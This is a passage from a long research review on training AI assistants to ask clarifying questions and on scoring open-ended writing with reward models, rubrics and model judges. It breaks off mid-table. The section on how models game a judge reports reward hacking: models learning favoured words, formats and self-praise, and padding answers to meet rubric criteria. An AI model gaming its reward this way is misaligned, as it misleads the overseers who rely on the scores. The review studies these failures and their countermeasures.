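In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) gave each simulated user a persona, such as a bistro owner who enjoys art and music, and an everyday request, such as which wine goes with steak. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote a reference answer. The assistant then held ten short conversations for each pairing of persona and request, and the researchers kept the one that made the reference answer most probable. They trained the assistant on these conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, its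 answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. An assistant trained only on questions can lose the ability to answer, so the researchers also trained it on its own final answers. When they used GPT-4's answers instead, the assistant started making things up, perhaps because GPT-4 had drawn on facts about the persona that never came up in the conversation.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated the next exchange before deciding which reply was better. Suppose four users ask the same question about football, and two of them mean the American game. An answer about American football satisfies two users, so asking "Which kind?" is rated higher if it leads to the right answer for three. In a tie, the direct answer is rated higher, which discourages needless questions. On factual questions, this training improved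 the match with the users' intended answers by 4% to 5% over training on comparisons that judged each reply by itself. It also made models 3% more accurate at judging when to ask.

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended this to longer tasks, including writing documents and code. The program continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, then scores the whole conversation for the quality of the result, its length, and how engaging a model judge finds it. Task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the best untrained alternative, but they started low. For example, the share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study where 201 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. Some praised it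 for raising things they hadn't thought of, but one complained that it asked for information they had already given.

An example from Wu and colleagues supports the explanation that assistants ask few questions because their replies are scored one at a time. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes common words such as "the", which the user hadn't requested. Another asks about the details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the questions scored much higher when the replies were scored on a simulation of the rest of the conversation.

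If that were the whole explanation, training on longer conversations should make a model ask more about ambiguous requests without asking more about clear ones. Wu and colleagues tested their model on questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
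| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| The same Llama model after training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model became better at choosing when to ask. But it also asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear questions, as we would expect if part of the problem were that it judges ambiguity poorly. The experiment can't fully separate the explanations, because the judge's score for engagement may have rewarded questions directly.

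### Hiding details from a full description

A score for the finished result doesn't show which missing details the assistant found. Pranav M R and colleagues made this measurable by starting with a complete description and removing parts of it. Their method has six steps:

1. Take a long description of a photograph, written by a person.
2. Have a language model split it into separate details, each with an importance from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
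3. Hide between 1 and 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often.
4. Have a model rewrite the remaining details as a short request.
5. Let the assistant question a simulated user who knows the whole description but answers only what it asks.
6. Have the assistant write a new description, and have a model judge check it for the hidden details.

The reward is the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovers:

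reward = Σ *wᵢ* × *cᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here, *wᵢ* is the importance of hidden detail *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the new description includes it and 0 if it doesn't. Both sums cover only the hidden details, so the assistant gets no credit for repeating the request.

One of the test requests was for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It left out eight details. Suppose that the assistant asks what is on the sign and what is behind it, and learns three of them:

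| Hidden detail | Importance | Recovered in this example? |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | Yes |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 | Yes |
| The sky is blue | 0.7 | Yes |
| The sign has a black outline | 0.7 | No |
| The light pole extends to the left | 0.7 | No |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 | No |
| The birds sit apart | 0.6 | No |
| There is a tree | 0.5 | No |

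The reward is 2.3 / 5.4, or 0.43. If every detail counts equally, it is 3 / 8, or 0.38. The researchers used equal weights in training and found that the assistants ranked in the same order under both versions.

The program trains the assistant, a version of Qwen3-8B, by running 32 conversations for each request and comparing their rewards. If the average reward is 0.38, training makes a conversation that scores 0.50 more likely and one that scores 0.25 less likely. The assistant can guess some details, such as a blue sky, without asking. Those guesses tend to raise the reward in all 32 conversations, so the comparison mostly favours better questions.

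After training, the assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details when it could ask one question for each, up from 27.7%. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before training. It had therefore learned to ask better questions but not to guess better.

In the later study with people, the trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more broad ones, such as what the background should include. The simulated user was supposed to reveal one detail at a time, yet 31% of its answers to the trained assistant contained at least two hidden details. An audit found that the simulated user hardly ever volunteered details on topics the assistant hadn't asked about. So some of the assistant's improvement came from asking for more at once, though it hadn't tricked the simulated user. In tests where trained assistants could choose how many questions to ask,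 they recovered 45 to 58 percentage points more than the original assistant. Only 6 to 17 points of that advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions, so longer conversations seem to account for most of it.

The training was less successful at teaching the assistant when to stop asking. When the assistant could decide how many questions to ask, it stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This may be because the program had set the number of questions during training, so the assistant had never practised the decision. The reward also didn't include a penalty for asking. The researchers trained another version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. That version did no better with these users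 than the version trained with patient ones.

### Seventy-six people and a picture to copy

Pranav M R and colleagues then had 76 people use the original and trained assistants. In each of six rounds, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system then made one picture. The researchers offered a bonus for close matches.

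| Average per round | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's request alone, using embeddings that give identical pictures a similarity of 1. The trained assistant's advantage is statistically significant but small on that scale, and nobody checked whether participants could see it. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and not significant when they answered one or none, which again suggests that the advantage came from the questions.

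People answered fewer questions but wrote more in reply to each, and the questions were about 21 words longer. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. That explanation fits the shorter rounds and better pictures, although some people may have tired of long questions. The researchers didn't ask people which assistant felt like less work.

The result also doesn't show that the assistant knew when to ask and when to get on with the job. Both versions in this study asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped them, so the study tested only which questions they asked.

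The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so their standard was fixed and they could find most answers there. The researchers acknowledge that people's preferences are often uncertain or still changing. Someone who wants a Valentine's card may have nothing to look at when the assistant asks what the second verse should include. The kind of broad question that worked well for the caution sign could then be the hardest to answer.

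### Users who cannot say what they want

The simulated user in *DiscoverLLM* can't describe a wish until the assistant brings it up. For the card, one branch of the tree of wishes might go from "affectionate" to "affectionate but teasing" to "teases him about his snoring". At first, the user knows only that the card should be affectionate. If the assistant asks, "What tone would you like?", the user can't give a useful answer. If it asks whether the card should tease him, or shows the line about the tractor, the user discovers the second wish and may discover the third.

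Kim and colleagues account for near misses by treating each wish as undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The user can only hint at an emerging wish. Each wish starts with a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong option counts for 0.25 toward it.

Suppose the user would like a poem about a cat, and the threshold for that wish is 0.6. The assistant offers a dog and a rabbit, which together count for 0.5. This isn't enough, so the program lowers the threshold to 0.1. The assistant next offers a hamster, which counts for 0.25. This exceeds the threshold, so the wish starts to emerge. The user can now say something like "maybe another kind of pet", but can't yet ask for a cat.

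For most of the training, the reward for each reply was:

reward = newly discovered wishes − min(0.001 × max(0, length − 250), 1)

Length is measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The first 250 carry no penalty, and the penalty never exceeds one point. A reply of 650 tokens that leads to two discoveries therefore scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A short reply that only asks what tone the user wants scores 0 if the user can't answer. This method gives the assistant a direct reason to offer several options, unlike the methods that only reveal hidden facts.

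### Exploring and refining

An assistant has to explore when the user is vague and refine when they become specific. Offering new options every time works less well, because users discover some wishes only after the assistant has developed an idea. For example, a user can't discover that they want a cat until they know they want a pet.

Kim and colleagues examined every run of three consecutive replies in conversations about stories. Before training, 91% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained only refinements of a single draft. After the model learned to imitate high-scoring conversations, the imbalance reversed, and 43% of runs contained only new options or questions. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies produced a more balanced mix of the two kinds of reply, and reinforcement learning produced the most balanced mix.

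The table shows how these versions did with simulated users who wanted a story. The first column leaves out wishes that every model uncovered and wishes that none uncovered.

| Qwen3-8B | Wishes discovered | Specific wishes met by the final story | How interactive a model judge found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2% | 30.4% | 36.2 |
| Untrained, with instructions to help the user explore | 39.0% | 30.8% | 62.9 |
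| After imitation | 34.9% | 31.0% | 90.4 |
| After imitation and paired comparisons | 44.0% | 33.4% | 72.1 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 45.2% | 33.7% | 83.1 |

The model judge gave its highest score to the version that explored most, even though that version uncovered no more of the users' wishes than the untrained model. A developer who trains an assistant to seem interactive could easily end up with one that keeps offering choices and never settles on anything.

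Full training improved discovery, but the final stories still met only about a third of the specific wishes. Five turns may be too few, and the options also lacked variety, which better sets of drafts would address. In technical writing, the trained assistant sometimes varied the wrong things, when it first needed to get the conventional structure of an article right. On these articles, the best version of one of the two models only matched the untrained one.

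A version trained on stories also helped simulated users with tasks it hadn't been trained on, including travel plans and website components. The gains remained when the researchers replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the simulated user.

COLLABLLM uncovered slightly fewer wishes in stories than the untrained Llama model it came from, 37.3% compared with 38.2%. It had been trained to ask clarifying questions, which these simulated users often couldn't answer. The comparison favours *DiscoverLLM*, whose training had prepared it for such users. However, *DiscoverLLM* also produced the documents closest to the target article in a smaller test, where the simulated users had a complete article in mind and could answer questions about it. COLLABLLM's documents were less close to the target than the untrained model's. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' own findings, so differences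 in the set-up may matter a good deal.

### Seventy-five writers

Kim and colleagues asked 75 people to each write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Everyone exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and then rated the experience out of 10. Among people who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the experience 8 or more, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions to help the user explore.

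These differences are very weak evidence. If each group had 25 people, the percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 satisfied people, so the trained assistant beat the original by one person. Chance could easily explain that difference, and also the difference of three between the highest and lowest groups. People who used the trained assistant also rated their writing higher and finished somewhat faster, but those findings don't make up for such small groups.

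In their comments, people said the untrained model followed commands well but made only minor changes and wrote "generic" text. The version with instructions helped people come up with their own ideas, but some felt it wasted time before starting. People praised the trained assistant for turning short thoughts into finished passages, and one said it "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". When one person asked it to adjust an idea, it removed the idea completely.

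The researchers also used the conversations to check two assumptions behind the simulated user. The first is that people keep a preference once they have discovered it. Only 4 of the 75 people clearly reversed one, for example by choosing free verse and then asking for rhyme. The second is that people work on one aspect at a time, but 11 people switched back and forth. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a short writing task, but the check can't show whether the drafts revealed people's preferences or created them.

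### Would the assistant have done as well without asking?

A conversation can include a question and end well even if the question made no difference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure that difference by returning to the same point in a conversation and continuing it in two ways. In some continuations, the assistant asks a particular question. In the others, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own. The value of the question is then:

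value = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

Suppose cards score 0.9 on average when the assistant asks about tone and 0.7 when it doesn't, so the question is worth 0.2. If the assistant later learns to infer the tone from the user's earlier messages and reaches 0.9 without asking, the question is worth nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring the value of questions as the assistant improves.

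Their definition differs from the standard value of information, which assumes that the assistant makes the best use of every answer. A small model could realistically ignore an answer and gain nothing from it, or misuse it and end up with a worse result.

The results of the paired continuations are used to train both the assistant and a separate predictor that estimates the value of each possible question. When the assistant is in use, it asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

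With Qwen3-4B, this training had the highest average score in all ten test settings, which covered tasks such as travel planning and customer service. In travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor early in training, scores were 1.3 to 6.7 points lower in the six settings they checked. Without the predictor, the assistant still scored 59.5% in travel planning, keeping most of its advantage, so the assistant itself had learned something about asking.

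But the assistant sometimes gave the right answer without resolving every missing point. On one set of requests with missing information, it answered correctly 48.4% of the time but resolved every missing point only 34.9% of the time. That may be harmless in a factual task if the unresolved points didn't affect the answer, but in a creative task, a score that leaves them out might also leave out what the user cared about.

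The method would suit the choice between asking, offering options and committing, although the researchers compared only asking with carrying on. A developer could add continuations in which the assistant shows three drafts, then compare all the continuations for the same simulated user. This would measure the values that had to be assumed in the earlier calculations about the card. Training this way with real people would be much harder, because a person can't answer a question and then return to the same conversation as if they hadn't.

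### Asking for an expert's knowledge

Professional tasks often have standards that an expert takes for granted. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used writing tasks described by 266 professionals in fields such as medicine, law and teaching. The researchers showed the assistant the aim of the task and the background facts, but hid the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document.

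The program rewards each question separately instead of waiting to score the document. A question gets 1 point if the simulated user needs at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. This is useful because it is hard to tell from a long document's score which of five questions helped.

GPT-4o then wrote each document using the answers. The documents met 65% of the requirements when the questions came from the trained Qwen model, and 50% when they came from the same model before training. A version trained to imitate made-up conversations with good questions reached only 46%.

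Three people with graduate-level backgrounds also compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time, with the rest tied. For outlines of the finished documents, the figures were 50% and 22%. The evaluation was small, and the three people judged the questions partly on whether they would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session, which is different from whether a user would want to answer them.

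In one example, a teacher needs a plan for a maths class of six- and seven-year-olds. One of the trained model's questions is "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", followed by a request to make it adapt to the children's engagement. The simulated user can answer because it has the expert procedure. A real teacher might reply that this is what they wanted the assistant to work out. The reward doesn't distinguish between a question about what the user wants and one that asks the user to do the task they wanted help with.

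### What does each method assume about the user?

| Method | What the simulated user has | Can they answer a direct question? | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues, STaR-GATE | A persona | Yes | Conversations that make a model answer more probable |
| Zhang and colleagues, future turns | One intended meaning | Yes, if the question addresses the ambiguity | Replies that lead to the right answer for most users |
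| Wu and colleagues, COLLABLLM | A goal, such as a complete article | Usually | A good result, a short conversation and engagement |
| Pranav M R and colleagues, hidden details | A full description | Yes, if the description covers it | Recovering hidden details |
| Huang and colleagues, information gathering | Expert steps and requirements | Yes | Questions that draw on hidden text |
| Huang and colleagues, CLEAT | Goals and limits for a task | Usually | Questions that improve on carrying on |
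| Kim and colleagues, DiscoverLLM | A tree of wishes, mostly undiscovered | Only if the question names the wish | New discoveries and short replies |

Most of these simulated users are like the person who wants a funny card but forgot to say so. The one in *DiscoverLLM* is closer to the person who would recognize the right card when they saw it. None of them forms a preference while reading the drafts.

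Simulated users also rarely include someone who would be happy with any card. In *DiscoverLLM*, each simulated user is based on a finished work, and these works yielded an average of about 27 wishes. An assistant trained on such users can learn to expect that there is always more to discover, which could annoy someone with ten minutes to catch the post. Zhang and colleagues' rule for ties gives the assistant a reason not to question such a person, as does CLEAT's practice of asking only when the predicted value is above zero.

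A developer could train one assistant on a mixture of all these users, each starting with the same request for a card. The assistant would have to work out from each user's reactions which kind they were. If it asked about tone and the user said "funny", it could write the card. If the user said "I don't know", it could show them three different openings, and if the user said "anything will do", it could finish without another question. The developer would still have to decide how common each kind of user should be, because an assistant rarely trained with users who don't mind will learn to keep asking them what they want.

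## How can open-ended work be rewarded without a verifier?

An assistant can know exactly what a user wants and still write a bad card. Training with simulated users can teach it to find out that the user wants a joke about the coffee, but the training still needs a way to score the joke.

### Turning comparisons into scores

One source of such scores is a reward model trained on people's choices between drafts. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for stories, mentions one dataset of 43,827 such choices for creative writing. The reward model gives each draft a score *r*, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

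*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the card about coffee scores 2 and the card about the tractor scores 1, a rater has a 73% chance of preferring the coffee card. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss to reduce is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the card the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the coffee card and 1.31 if they picked the tractor card, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

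However, a 73% preference for the coffee card could come from raters who all lean slightly towards it, or from a divided group in which 73% would always choose it and 27% would always choose the joke. The reward model learns the same difference in scores either way.

### What does averaging do to divided tastes?

Suppose raters compare three cards. Card A is tender, card C is a joke, and card B is a bit of both.

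| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 40% | C | B | A |
| 20% | B | A | C |

Adding up how often each card beats the other two gives these totals:

| Card | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tender) | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B (a bit of both) | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C (a joke) | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |

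The compromise wins, although only 20% of raters put it first. Reinforcement learning would then push the assistant towards writing card B for everyone.

This way of adding up votes is called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count whenever the choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

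A compromise may be the best single card. If people value their first choice at 10, their second at 6 and their last at 2, card B is worth 6.8 on average, more than A (6.0) or C (5.2). But if a second choice is worth only 3, card B drops to 4.4 and card A is best at 5.4. The raters would make the same choices in both cases, so the reward model would be trained on the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Their example is a college advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though including it matters far more to those who need it than leaving it out matters to everyone else.

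The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When they combined the two groups, the model attributed much more of the variation in scores to a hidden factor. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Using the bottom of the predicted range instead of a single score cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points.

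For a Valentine's card, relying on the bottom of the range would favour a card nobody hates, which is probably a bland one. A wide range would be more useful as a sign that people disagree and that the assistant should therefore ask about tone or show two cards. If it finds out which card each user prefers, every user gets one worth 10.

### Can each user have their own reward model?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

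*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*x*, *y*) · *V*(*w* + *δ*ᵤ)

- *e*(*x*, *y*) is a list of numbers that represents the request and the answer.
- *V* picks out a few qualities that the method has learned to look for.
- *w* is how much people in general care about each quality.
- *δ*ᵤ is how far user *u* departs from that.

Suppose a card scores 2 for playfulness and 1 for tenderness, and people in general weight playfulness at 0.5 and tenderness at 1. The shared reward is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. For a user whose weight is 1 higher for playfulness and 0.5 lower for tenderness, the same card would score 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5.

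The method worked on made-up users with strongly opposed tastes, where personal rewards predicted 91% of choices and one shared reward predicted 52%. With real people, the personal part added nothing measurable. In a dataset with about 225 comparisons per user, the shared part alone raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. For new users, learning from five comparisons made predictions about one percentage point less accurate than treating them like everyone else.

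This doesn't show that people have the same taste. Eldagla and colleagues point out that individual preferences may be weaker than those the researchers planted, or take a form the method can't represent. One of their two real datasets focuses on questions about values, where taste in writing may hardly come up. By contrast, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that separate reward models for groups of raters fit each group better. But an assistant that has seen someone pick three cards has little reason to rely on a personal reward model instead of asking a question.

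### Scoring a card with a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into criteria that a model judge can check one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the following steps for questions in medicine and science:

1. A language model reads a request and a good reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
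3. The assistant writes 16 answers to the request.
4. A model judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

A rubric for the funny card might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the coffee | 1.0 | Yes |
| Has a joke that is affectionate, not cruel | 0.7 | No |
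| Fits on one side of a card | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids stock phrases such as "guiding light" | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76, even though the card was meant to be funny and has no good joke. Fixed weights can be hard to get right. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10.

They compared several rewards on HealthBench, a test that scores medical conversations against criteria written by doctors:

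| What the judge used in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the rubric's advantage over a plain reference answer disappeared when the model had to write the rubric without a reference answer. That is a problem for creative work, because a reference answer shows only one way to succeed.

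A developer can also use one general list of criteria, such as "the response is concise", for every request. This takes less work than writing a rubric for each request, but Gunjal and colleagues found that it did worse because the list missed what individual requests needed.

### Letting a model judge its own stories

Comparing two stories is often easier than giving one a mark out of 10, since an "8" means little without something to compare it with. A model may also be able to recognise a story that is better than the ones it usually writes. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, write several stories and pick the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to the model's ordinary ones, and the advantage grew as the model had more stories to choose from.

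The researchers then used the model's own judgments to train it. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared every pair on one criterion, such as the plot. A story that beat five of the other seven earned a reward of 5/7. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added another criterion. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the rest.

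They added criteria gradually because, when they trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on it but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred stories from each trained version to the original model's on one writing test:

| Type of reward | All criteria from the start | A new criterion every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
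| Separate marks | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from using comparisons. Adding criteria gradually helped less, and changing their order moved the final figure by up to seven points. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the fully trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can improve its writing without a stronger teacher. But the comparison was with a small model's earlier work, and the annotators were not the people who had asked for the stories.

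With a general list of 13 criteria, the method produced a 14.6% gain on HealthBench, compared with 13.5% for separate rubrics and 8.3% for ordinary rubric training. So a general list can compete with separate rubrics, at least when training introduces the criteria gradually.

Some judges also explain their choices. The one in *UniCreative* (2026) writes criteria for each request before comparing two answers. This makes its reasons easier to inspect, but a judge can give sensible reasons for a poor choice.

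### How do models game a judge?

A model in training learns whatever earns a high score, including tricks that don't improve the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It is hard to study because nobody knows the true quality of a poem, so in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself.

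The model learned to exploit the weakness in six of eight experiments. In one set of tasks, it found the favoured words by about step 116, the format by step 301 and self-praise by step 478. It tended to find a trick sooner when good answers already used it. Other abilities also declined. On a separate writing test, a model trained on health questions scored 4.1 without a planted weakness and 3.3 after learning to praise itself.

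Ordinary judges have weaknesses even when nobody has planted them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and checked the judge's decisions with three stronger models. With a weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion.

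A better judge didn't solve the problem, because a model can also exploit what a rubric leaves out. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual accuracy. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

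A card could go wrong in the same way. If the rubric rewards mentioning the coffee, the wedding, his kindness and their future, the assistant can earn full marks with a card that reads like a list.

### Whose taste does the judge have?

Model judges also tend to prefer writing by AI. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed sections from good academic papers and had two leading models write replacements. Model judges preferred the replacements to the originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judges used rubrics written by a model, they gave the replacement the higher score every time. Those rubrics listed everything a section might cover, so the human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

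*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar reversal for literature reviews. Experts ranked human-written drafts first, but the model judge rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge's assessments of stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity, and the judge favoured stories by AI.

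One possible reason is that training makes a model both write more predictably and prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed models through training and found little sign of this change in preference. However, it found that the trained judges misapplied the word "creative". When asked which of two texts was more creative, one judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. A developer who rewards "creativity" should therefore first check that the judge can distinguish a coherent story from scrambled text.

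### Which countermeasures work?

One simple defence is to change the criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at every step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion would not always earn a reward. They trained with a cheap judge and checked progress with a stronger one.

| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | Best score from the stronger judge | Average score late in training |
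|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% ignored | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% ignored | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring criteria reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping at the best point, near step 200, would have helped much more, even with the full rubric. The cheap judge's scores kept rising, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need a stronger judge. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores.

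Other methods change the rubric itself. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between a model's answers, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training starts. Both make a rubric harder to exploit, but they don't ensure that it describes good writing.

Li and colleagues reward open-ended work by learning rubrics from expert writing. They show a language model passages by experts beside another model's attempts at the same passages. The first model then revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher. On papers held back for checking, the experts' passages scored an average of 4.2 points below the other model's attempts before the revisions and 2.8 points above them after several revisions. The researchers then used the new rubrics as a reward for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

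The model's score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the original human text scores 10. In a small blind test, the researchers preferred its stories to the untrained model's by 19 to 1. Its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, perhaps because the judge used in training was too weak.

The new rubrics could be gamed too. After one round of training on academic papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained with, higher than the human authors' score. But its score on the next set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0, and the researchers had to train on both sets to fix this. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, and the rubric score didn't reflect the problem. Adding a program that compared features such as sentence length with the original brought the average down to 20 without lowering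 the rubric score.

Without a target length, models wrote sections up to three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it. Li and colleagues therefore gave the model one, which is also easy to do for a card.

### Rubrics that invent a standard

Even a rubric that nobody can game may describe something the user never wanted. The request "Help me write a Valentines day card to my husband" doesn't state 7 to 20 criteria, so a language model asked to produce them has to guess. It might write "expresses sincere affection" and "includes a shared memory". A user who wants a joke doesn't want the first, and someone with ten minutes to catch the post may not care about either. Training on this rubric would still teach the assistant to write sincere cards. It would also discourage the assistant from asking the user questions, because a question meets neither criterion.

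Using expert writing doesn't solve this problem. Some of the fiction Li and colleagues selected was by winners of major prizes, whose standards may not suit a limerick about snoring.

A safer rubric checks only what the user asked for. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains reward models on pairs in which the worse answer comes from dropping some of the stated requirements. This trains the reward model to detect that a card has left out a requested mention of coffee, but not to assess anything the user hasn't mentioned.

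Qiu, Zhao and colleagues look for the missing standards in a user's writing in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026). A model proposes criteria based on several past texts, then drops any that those texts don't consistently meet. Training rewards it for criteria that score the user's real writing above AI imitations. If someone always writes short sentences and never uses exclamation marks, the rubric can include both habits. But the rubric describes how they usually write, and they may want help with a greeting card because they don't want it to sound like their emails.

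When training with simulated users, a developer can write a separate rubric for each user based on that user's hidden goal, so the same card can earn different scores from different rubrics. If a user has no hidden preference about tone, the developer shouldn't add one to the rubric. The rubric could accept any tone and check only that the card is well written and contains no made-up memories.

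## How can one test whether an assistant handles unstated standards well?

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 100 requests, 40 of which need a clarifying question. An assistant that always asks makes the right decision 40 times, and one that never asks makes it 60 times, but neither shows any judgement because it treats every request the same way. An assistant that asks about exactly 40 requests could be right every time, or only about 52 times if it chooses them at random, so the rate of asking alone doesn't show whether it asks about the right requests.

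A better test compares how often the assistant asks a clarifying question when a request needs one with how often it asks when the request doesn't. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* using VagueBench, a test they built from real requests to a commercial AI assistant. They selected 4,930 detailed requests and made vaguer versions of each. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". The assistant should ask about the vague version and answer the detailed one.

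The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none asked about more than 10.8% of the vaguest requests. They then tried several ways of making one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The table's last column averages the share of vague requests it asked about and the share of complete requests it answered without asking, so a model that always asks or never asks scores 50%.

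| Qwen3.5-27B | Asked about the vaguest requests | Asked about complete requests | Balanced score |
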